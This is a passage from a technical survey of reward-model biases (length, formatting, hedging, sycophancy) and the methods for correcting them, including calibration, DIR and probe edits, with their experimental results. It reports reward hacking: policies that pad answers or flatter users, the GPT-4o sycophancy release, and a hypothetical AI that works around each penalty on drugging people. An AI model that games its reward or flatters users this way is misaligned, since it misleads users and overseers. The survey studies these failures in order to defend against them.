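A simple way to estimate the bias at 300 characters is to average the scores of all answers close to that length. The method refines this with local regression. For each answer, it selects a fixed fraction of the data with the most similar lengths and fits a straight line to their scores, giving the closest lengths the most weight. It then reduces the influence of outliers and repeats the fit a few times. The fitted values form a curve of typical score against length, and the calibrated reward is the original score minus the curve's height at that answer's length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

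Because the curve can bend, it would fit the bonus that fell and rose again in the three-length example. It also adapts to the scale of the scores, unlike a fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 per character had no effect on some reward models because their scores were so large.

The subtraction assumes that there are enough answers at every length, that the bias changes smoothly with length, and that true quality does not depend on length, on average, across the data. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In the earlier example of the padded answer and the bicycle puncture, the longer answer scored 0.6 higher on both prompts but deserved the higher score only on the puncture prompt. A curve fitted to those scores would rise by 0.6 between 150 and 400 tokens, so subtracting it would leave both pairs tied, including the one where the longer answer was better.

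Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for some kinds of prompt. They suggest multiplying the correction by a constant $\gamma$, so that a developer who knows how length relates to quality can remove more or less than the whole curve.

The main test used 33 reward models and RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The average size of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, and the average benchmark score rose by about 2.9 points. Adding a fixed penalty before the calibration raised the gain to 3.1 points. But always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time on its "Chat Hard" subset, so a reward model that stops favouring length will score higher even if it judges content no better. The best value of $\gamma$ was 1.4, which overcorrects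 for length and mildly favours short answers.

The training results are stronger evidence. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the researchers scored five answers from a chat model and made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Chat model and reward model | Win rate, original reward | Win rate, calibrated | Characters, original reward | Characters, calibrated |
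|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

A fixed penalty achieved much of this gain. With Llama-3-8B and the GRM reward model, it reached a win rate of 48.4, so the fitted curve added about two points to a gain of more than seven. The curve's main advantage is that it didn't need tuning for each reward model.

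The chat model generated all the answers in this experiment before training, so one curve fitted to them covered all the data used for DPO. Online reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, and if their lengths or content shift, the old curve may no longer describe the bias. Developers could refit the curve during training, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Removing dependence of any shape

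If correlation misses some kinds of dependence, the obvious remedy is a measure that misses none. Mutual information is such a measure. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance, and it is zero only if they are fully independent. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use it in a method called DIR. They look for a reward model that maximises

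$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which answer wins, and $b$ is a label for the unwanted feature. The usual Bradley-Terry training takes care of the first term.

Nobody can calculate the second term exactly for a large model, so DIR minimises an estimated upper bound. For length, the label $b$ records whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The reward model turns each answer into a vector of internal values, and DIR takes the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta h$. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict the label from $\Delta h$. Over a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate is

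$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The first part measures how well the classifier predicts each pair's own label, and the second measures how well the same predictions fit labels drawn from the whole batch. Suppose half the labels are "longer" and the classifier always assigns the correct label a probability of 90%. The first part averages −0.11 and the second −1.20, so the estimate is 1.10. If the classifier can only assign it 50%, both parts are −0.69 and the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model's representation so that the classifier fails. The reward model computes its scores from that representation, so if the representation contained no information about the label, the scores wouldn't either.

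In principle, this is a much stronger guarantee than zero correlation, but it has limits in practice. The estimate depends on a two-layer classifier, and a better classifier might still recover the label. The guarantee also covers only the length label, which doesn't record how much longer an answer is. It applies to the training pairs, not to what a policy writes later.

On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, DIR's scores had a Pearson correlation with length of 0.468, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model. This was the lowest correlation of the methods compared, but most of it remained. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PPO with the DIR reward raised the average over nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 66.2, and answers to Arena-Hard prompts averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the baseline. About three-quarters of the benchmark gain came from one trivia test, TriviaQA, where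 the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9, while reading comprehension got worse. Because the length correlation changed so little, it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to removing length bias.

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 applies the method more strongly. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 47.9% to 64.4%, but accuracy on its easy pairs, where simple cues usually point to the right answer, fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. Li, Cheng and colleagues call the effect of the higher setting "over-correction".

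DIR also works for features that aren't numbers. To test it on flattery, the researchers put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of some answers in the training data. In one setting, the phrase appeared in 40% of the data, and in 70% of those cases it was in the preferred answer. They then added it to the rejected answers in a test set. An ordinary reward model chose correctly in 82.6% of these pairs and DIR in 88.6%. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's whole representation without targeting any particular bias, reached 87.2%.

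For the formatting test, the training data included a small number of planted pairs in which a bold or list-formatted answer was wrongly marked as better. The ordinary reward model then favoured bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both rates to within two percentage points of 50%.

These experiments show that the method can suppress a feature that correlation-based methods cannot easily express as a number. They provide less evidence about sycophancy as users encounter it, because a model can endorse a user's mistake in many ways without using a set phrase, and agreeing with the user is often correct.

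### What someone has to specify

DIR needs a bias label $b$ for every training pair, so it does not discover biases. The researchers had labels for flattery because they had inserted the flattering phrase themselves. In ordinary preference data, somebody would have to read the answers or build a classifier to find the flattering ones, and the classifier's mistakes would carry over to the reward model. *ODIN* and post-hoc calibration need a numerical measure of the feature for each answer, which is easy to get for length or the number of headings and bold phrases, but much harder for unearned confidence.

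The product of experts comes closest to an exception, since its loss contains no label. But Shen and colleagues had to guess that a small, noisy model would learn length, and they could only check this by measuring length. Removing flattery this way would require a different design and examples of flattery to test it on.

Correcting for several features at once is harder because the corrections can interfere with each other. When Huang and colleagues calibrated for length and formatting together, the average gain on RewardBench was 2.6 points, less than the 2.9 from length alone. They suggest that the two features overlap, and that their method treated them as equally important when they weren't. DIR uses a separate classifier for each bias. In the flattery test above, adding a length classifier to the one for flattery cut accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%, which lost most of the gain over the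 ordinary reward model. With the phrase in 80% of the data, the loss was only about one point. The combined version had the best overall score on RM-Bench in both settings, so controlling two features can still be worthwhile. But each of these methods targets only features that someone has already noticed and found a way to measure or label, so the reward model may keep rewarding others.

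## When the penalised feature also carries information

Most of the corrections described so far treat the named feature as worthless. Post-hoc calibration, for example, assumes that longer answers are no better on average. When that is wrong, the correction removes credit that some answers deserved. Developers need a way to decide whether a feature deserves credit, and preference data often can't provide one.

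### A test for spurious features

Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature by comparing answers that match in every other listed respect. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ be the features of interest, such as length, hedging and agreement with the user, and let $R$ be the true reward. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x, \phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big].$$

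In words, the expected true reward doesn't depend on $\phi_i$ once the prompt and the other features are fixed. The averages are taken over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test the reward model. Any feature that doesn't meet this condition is "structurally relevant".

A spurious feature deserves no credit, so any credit the reward model gives it is excess. But an artifact isn't necessarily spurious, and it may deserve part of the credit it gets.

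The definition is harder to apply than it looks because whether length counts as spurious depends on which other features are listed. Suppose one of two proofs of the same theorem is longer because it proves a lemma that the other only asserts. If the list includes "justifies every step", the proofs differ on that feature too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. Among proofs that justify the same steps, extra lines may well add nothing, in which case length is spurious. But if the list contains only length and formatting, longer proofs will be better on average because more of them are complete, so length is structurally relevant.

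An honest hedge raises a different problem. Suppose the true reward for an answer is as follows:

| | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that a hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and slightly raise the score of a wrong one, and these values follow that order. With correctness on the list, hedging is structurally relevant because it changes the reward in both rows. Without it, the result depends on how often plain and hedged answers are correct. If half of all answers are correct whether or not they hedge, both columns average 0.5 and hedging looks spurious. If the writer is honest, so that 80% of plain answers but only 20% of hedged ones are correct, the averages are 0.80 and 0.32. Hedging then looks harmful, although most of the hedges improved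 their answers.

Suppose a user says, "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra." Every correct reply agrees, so once the prompt and correctness are fixed, agreement can't vary among the correct replies and the equation holds trivially. Lamparth and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that each feature can change while the others stay the same, but they admit this assumption is fragile for natural language. A very short answer, for instance, can't contain many exclamation marks. If correctness isn't on the list, agreement is valuable when the user says Canberra and harmful when the user says Sydney, so a single penalty for agreement can't be right for both.

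The definition also classifies whole features, but most natural features are mixtures. Length helps directly when it makes an answer more complete, but it also varies with hedging, flattery and padding. Under the definition, a partly useful feature like this is structurally relevant. A developer who removes length from the reward is in effect treating it as spurious, regardless of the test's result.

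### Why comparisons can't settle the question

Several reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use, as when the functions differ only by a constant for each prompt.

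Confusing length with content can do harm. Suppose every answer in the data spends 50 tokens on each useful fact, with no padding. One reward function gives 1 point per fact, another gives 0.02 points per token, and a third averages the two. All three give every answer in the data the same score, so no number of comparisons between those answers can distinguish the functions. They differ on a 400-token answer with four facts and 200 tokens of padding, which gets 4 points from the first function, 8 from the second and 6 from the third. A policy trained on the second or third would learn to pad.

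*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. An exhaustive set contains every possible pair, including pairs with padded answers. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and a policy in training can write answers that the data leaves out.

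Even exhaustive comparisons would show only which answers labellers choose, not why. If labellers pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time, the extra text may have helped them, or they may have taken it as a sign of effort. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as verified answers or an experiment that changes only length.

Rankings also don't show how far apart the scores are. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the score gaps. A benchmark that checks only which answer scores higher can't show whether a reward model overvalues a feature slightly or greatly.

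### How length mixes information with padding

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the useful part of length from the rest. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. "Desirability" covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information, which rises with the word count. They estimate it with conditional entropy. They asked GPT-4 to answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts in different styles, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with its ordinary answers.

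Pasting an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and it won fewer than half of its comparisons. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also did much worse than ordinary ones. But when GPT-4 was free to write relevant detail, its longer answers won 66% of the time, while its concise answers won 16%. Human judges gave similar results, 62% and 11%. So length helped only when it came with information. This is partly true by construction, since the researchers define information mass as the part of quality that depends on length.

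They also compared human judgements with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to adjust for length. Their alternative compares each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word band.

| Style requested from GPT-4 | Human win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
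| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Hu and colleagues see the gaps between the first two columns as evidence against the length-controlled win rate. This is a little unfair, because that measure is meant to estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long. The last column is a better comparison, and it shrinks the errors from 24, 7 and 17 points to about 6, 2 and 10. The error for the answers in the bottom row is still serious, because people preferred them even to references of similar length, but the statistical adjustment removed their entire lead.

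The same method shows how much of a trained model's improvement might be due to length. DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, by 4.7 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 8.3 at 70 billion. Against references of similar length, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points, so length accounted for some of the improvement but not most of it.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

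Fein and colleagues tried to isolate the undesirable part of a feature by choosing their examples carefully. They tested five reward models. Four are recent and score well on benchmarks. Three of these are from Skywork's V2 series, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and the other is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

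Their edit acts on $h$, the vector of internal values from which a reward model computes an answer's score. To find the direction in which $h$ moves as answers become more verbose, the researchers average the vectors for a set of verbose correct answers and for a set of concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length one, is the probe:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}\rVert}.$$

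They then subtract from each answer's vector the part that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ that part disappears, so two answers whose vectors differ only along $p$ get the same score. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the probes perpendicular to one another. The method needs little labelled data and no retraining.

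If the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum $w^\top h$, the edit changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. This resembles a subtractive length penalty, with the model's internal signal of verbosity in place of the token count. The factor $w^\top p$ measures how much the model rewards that signal, so the penalty adapts to each model and changes sign if the model scores verbosity negatively. But the edit also removes anything else that lies along $p$, which would include some clarity if the verbose examples were clearer as well as longer.

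### Models that learned to dislike long answers

For the length test, the researchers used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, which supplied a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a wrong answer (184 words). The same model then lengthened the correct answer to 477 words on average. A reward model should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer, before and after the edit.

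| Reward model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Verbose correct, before | Verbose correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

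DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when both are short, and it appears to do well in the verbose test only because the correct answer is longer. When the edit removes that advantage, its choices are no better than guesses.

The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's model is 25 points less accurate when the correct answer is verbose, so it often prefers a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to avoid rewarding verbosity. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but the pattern appears in every model trained this way. A wrong answer is worse than either correct answer, even if a reader might reasonably prefer the concise correct answer to the verbose one.

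Correlation with length would have been misleading for these models. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, scores from AllenAI's model rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.37. A method that pushes this correlation towards zero would make the model reward length even less, although it already penalises long correct answers in maths. The probe increased the correlation to 0.44. For DeBERTa, which does reward length too much, the same method reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

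### Hedging and position

To test hedging, the researchers took questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. When only the correct answer included the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with individual models losing between 9.4 and 30.6 points. After the edit, the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

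The edited models favoured hedges selectively. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork's Llama-based model originally preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one almost every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the edit, it preferred the plain version in 65% of cases where it had ranked the answers correctly and in 34% where it hadn't. This is close to how honest hedging should work, since a warning is more useful when the model is likely to be wrong.

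The researchers also found position bias, where a reward model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list. Removing the relevant directions greatly reduced this bias in some models. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while that of Skywork's Llama-based model hardly changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

These edits did little visible damage to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% after removing the length, position, uncertainty and stated-confidence directions together. But the researchers' statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more, which is about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. A re-test by Lamparth and colleagues found that the length edit made best-of-N answers worse for one of the five reward models.

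### Biases that one direction can't isolate

Fein and colleagues class length, uncertainty and position as "low-complexity" biases, which a linear edit can reduce. They class sycophancy and sensitivity to model style as "high-complexity" biases, which are harder to reduce this way.

The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to the user's message and used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without it, so a wrong suggestion should have had no effect. The rate at which models favoured the user's wrong answer ranged from 0.237 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.633 for DeBERTa, and was 0.583 for AllenAI's model.

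Removing the agreement direction reduced some of these errors but also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions from users. On tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after. On questions it got wrong unaided, its rate of accepting correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the maths questions, AllenAI's model accepted wrong suggestions more often after the edit, up from 75.6% to 88.7%, and correct ones less often, down from 96.3% to 27.6%.

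The researchers support their division with a second test, which trains a linear classifier on the reward model's internal vectors. For length, the classifier separated verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in four of the five models, and removing one direction from the vectors eliminated most of that ability. For sycophancy, it did poorly at distinguishing agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. However, the length test measures whether the feature can be detected, while the sycophancy test measures whether its good and bad forms can be separated. Agreement may be just as easy to detect as length, but the reward model represents good and bad agreement similarly, so an edit that removes one also removes the other.

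Model style means the habits of wording that distinguish one language model's text from another's. The researchers measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then compared this with the answer's reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork reward model and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a single global correction, but the evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. In the classifier test, removing one direction left style about as hard to detect as length, and they report no failed attempt to remove style from the reward.

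### Two causes of overcorrection

Overcorrection occurs when a control lowers true reward because it reverses the bias or removes useful information. It differs from bias substitution, in which the policy shifts to another spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues attribute overcorrection to corrections that are too strong and to targeted features that are partly useful.

Suppose a reward model scores correct answers 1 point higher than wrong ones, but also adds 0.2 points per 100 words. A correct answer of 477 words then beats a wrong one of 184 words by about 1.6 points. A penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words reduces the lead to the correct margin of 1 point, while a penalty of 0.6 puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.17. Tuning the penalty can fix this problem completely because length should not affect the score at all, so the right penalty exactly cancels the length bonus.

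Fein and colleagues found an example when they removed reward models' preference for confident statements. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between that version's confidence level and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A higher correlation means better calibration.

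| Reward model | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the whole direction doubled the correlation for the Qwen model but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based models. At half strength, the edit raised the correlation for AllenAI's model and left it almost unchanged for Skywork's Llama-based model. The right setting depends on the reward model, and the researchers could find it only because they knew which answers were correct.

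When a penalised feature is partly useful, no value of $\alpha$ removes only the harmful part. A weaker edit for agreement would let the reward model accept more correct suggestions, but also more wrong ones, so developers can only choose the least harmful compromise. More data of the same kind probably won't help either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, in an artificial classification task with normally distributed data, refusing to use a predictive but fragile feature reduces accuracy even with unlimited training data.

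They suggest distinguishing the two causes by applying a correction at several partial strengths and measuring the true reward at each. If a weaker version improves on the uncorrected model, full strength was probably too strong. If every strength lowers the true reward, the feature it targets was probably useful. This requires a measure of true reward, which developers have for maths problems but usually not for open-ended conversation.

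## What a partial list of shortcuts can and cannot protect

Even a correction that suits its target perfectly leaves the reward model's other preferences alone. Named-artifact controls therefore face a general objection:

1. A reward model pays for many features beyond what they contribute to quality.
2. Developers can control only the features they have noticed and know how to measure.
3. Optimisation increases whichever features still pay.
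4. So a list of penalties leaves gaps, and a policy will tend to find them.

The harm from gaps in the list depends on what share of exploitable artifacts the controls cover and how strongly the reward model favours the rest.

Wang and colleagues suggest a reason to expect many artifacts. Training squeezes truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into a single number, so very different answers can get the same score. They call the traits that still raise the score "survivor features", and their examples include politeness, an authoritative tone, length and flattery. Optimisation moves towards these traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This account is a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments in which policies learned to write longer answers or to end Sudoku grids in 7.

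### What developers noticed, and when

The claim that developers know only some of the artifacts is based mostly on history. Length came first, used by Gao and colleagues as their example of a misleading feature in 2022. Singhal and colleagues measured its effect in 2023, and by then researchers were also documenting sycophancy in language models. Huang and colleagues corrected reward models for formatting in 2024. In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models overvalue confident statements and favour the style of particular language models.

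Some engineers probably knew of these biases before they were published, but a developer working from the 2023 literature would have controlled for length, perhaps tried to control for sycophancy, and probably left the rest alone. Nobody can tell from the publication dates how many artifacts remain to be found, but there is no obvious reason to think the list is now complete.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009, contained a shortcut that went unnoticed for years. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and that image classifiers had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models tested. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard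 network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some models trained on far larger collections did better, but none avoided the drop completely.

A developer can notice a feature and still fail to control it, as OpenAI found in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April made the model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and the updated model tended to give supportive but insincere answers.

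Sycophancy already had a name and a research literature by then, so the case shows that a developer can know about a feature in general and still release a model that exploits it. It is not an example of a penalty on one feature pushing a model onto another.

The single name "sycophancy" also covers many behaviours. Besides flattery, OpenAI listed validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. A penalty on compliments would miss most of these, and so would a test of whether the model accepts a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. OpenAI's planned remedies in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changing the model's training and standing instructions to steer it explicitly away from sycophancy. The company therefore added sycophancy to its list after users had encountered it. The list also needs repeated checking, because developers keep retraining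 their models. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early general version of the objection. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for that, so the AI turns to cocaine. They then penalise every drug on the official schedules, and the AI plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so.

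In each round, the AI maximises a goal $U_i$ and arrives at an option $X_i$ that its designers dislike. They subtract a penalty $P_i$ to get a new goal $U_{i+1}$, and behaviour looks acceptable for a while. Then the AI becomes able to consider more options, and the best of them under $U_{i+1}$ is very similar to $X_i$ but just outside what the penalty covers. An earlier wording of the entry, preserved on the online forum LessWrong, stresses that this can happen without the AI having any hidden preference for the forbidden option. Blocking the top-ranked option moves the next one to the top, and whatever made the first option rank highly usually makes similar options rank highly too.

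The argument applies under three conditions. First, the system must search for whatever best meets some criterion. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to list every one that resembles a bad option. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because banning the centre square leaves no similar move. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want, as they can in chess by defining checkmate. Training a policy on a reward model meets all three conditions, at least roughly. Training favours high-scoring answers, the number of possible answers is enormous, and the reward model exists only because nobody could write down the true reward.

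A commenter on the entry agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it would matter. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises some target while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that approach looked "totally doomed" to him. A reward model with a length penalty has that form, and it has worked reasonably well for its limited purpose, partly because the KL penalty keeps the policy from searching very far.

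The entry concludes that designers should list what a system may do instead of what it may not. That is hard to apply to open-ended writing. The thought experiment also assumes that the next shortcut is about as bad as the one before it. If it were much milder, a partial list could be good enough. Whether it is milder depends on how much weight the remaining features carry.

### Fixing one shortcut and exposing another

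Li and colleagues measured what happens to the remaining features in image classifiers. In classifier research, "shortcut" means both a misleading feature, such as a background, and the model's use of it. Most earlier tests contained only one shortcut, so the researchers built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car on a city or country background, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The classifier must classify the car as an urban type, such as a saloon, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time.

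They then applied four methods that rebalance training using labels for the shortcuts. The table gives results for one of them, domain-independent training. The first numeric column is accuracy on images with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training set. The other columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both point to the wrong answer.

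| Shortcut labels used | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object only | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

With labels for the background alone, the classifier stopped being misled by backgrounds but lost more than twice as much accuracy to misleading objects as before. The reverse happened with labels for the object alone. All four methods showed the same pattern, and the loss from the untreated shortcut grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Li and colleagues named this the "Whac-A-Mole" problem, after the arcade game where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

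Testing these classifiers only on misleading backgrounds would have made the background treatment look successful. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises the usual tests because they can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it now uses features relevant to the task.

In the last column, where both cues were misleading, all four methods did better than ordinary training, even with labels for only one shortcut. Treating only one shortcut therefore made results worse in some cases but better in the hardest ones.

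### When a partial list is enough

Li and colleagues left the explanation to future work. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) gives one for a simplified linear classifier. Each input has one core feature, which indicates the correct label, and several shortcuts, which usually agree with the label during training but may not later. A developer covers a shortcut by editing the training examples, for instance by swapping the backgrounds of photographs, so that the shortcut varies at random and the classifier can learn nothing from it.

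Every feature has a salience, which measures how strongly it pulls on the classifier's decision. For logistic regression with unlimited data, the salience is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of training examples in which the feature agrees with the label. The same formula gave headings a weight of 1.39 when they won 80% of comparisons. Now take a case where the core feature points to the correct label. Some uncovered shortcuts will agree with it (call them aligned) and others will point the wrong way (opposed). The classifier's margin is

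$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{opposed}} s_j,$$

where the sums include only uncovered shortcuts. The classifier is right if $M$ is above zero and wrong otherwise.

Suppose the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have saliences of 2 and 1.5. The margins are:

| Case | Neither covered | First covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts aligned | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
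| Only the first opposed | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the second opposed | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both opposed | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Covering the first shortcut makes the classifier misclassify the third case, which it previously got right because the first shortcut happened to point to the correct label and outweighed the second, which pointed to the wrong one. In general, covering an aligned shortcut lowers the margin by that shortcut's salience, so it causes an error whenever the margin was positive and no larger than the salience.

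The worst-case margin improves from −2.5 to −0.5. Every shortcut a developer covers raises this margin, because in the worst case all the uncovered shortcuts are opposed. Worst-case accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, but it may not rise either. In this example, the classifier still gets the last case wrong after the first shortcut is covered, so the partial fix introduces one error and corrects none.

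In Alavi's logistic model, the weight on the second shortcut stays exactly the same, so the classifier does not rely on it more. This effect arises because the first shortcut had been masking some of the harm.

The classifier gets every case right once the core feature outweighs the uncovered shortcuts combined, so the list doesn't have to cover every shortcut. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The core's salience is 1.39 and the shortcuts' are 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. Covering the first shortcut raises the worst margin from −4.0 to −1.0, which is still an error. Covering the second as well raises it to 0.98. The classifier still uses the third shortcut, but that shortcut is too weak to change any decision in which the core is right. The shortest sufficient list always consists of the most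 salient shortcuts.

This weakens the objection to partial lists, because developers don't need to find every artifact, only enough of the strong ones. But they can't tell whether they have found enough without some idea of how strong the unknown ones are.

The training data alone also can't show which features are shortcuts, just as preference comparisons can't separate length from content. Alavi proves this for one core feature and one shortcut. If the two features swap roles, the training data stays the same, but a classifier that was right in 90% of the cases where they disagree is now right in only 10%.

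### Tests on photographs

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of land birds and waterbirds, which he pasted onto scenes of land or water. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. A second shortcut, a faint "photostock" watermark, matched the label 90% of the time. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

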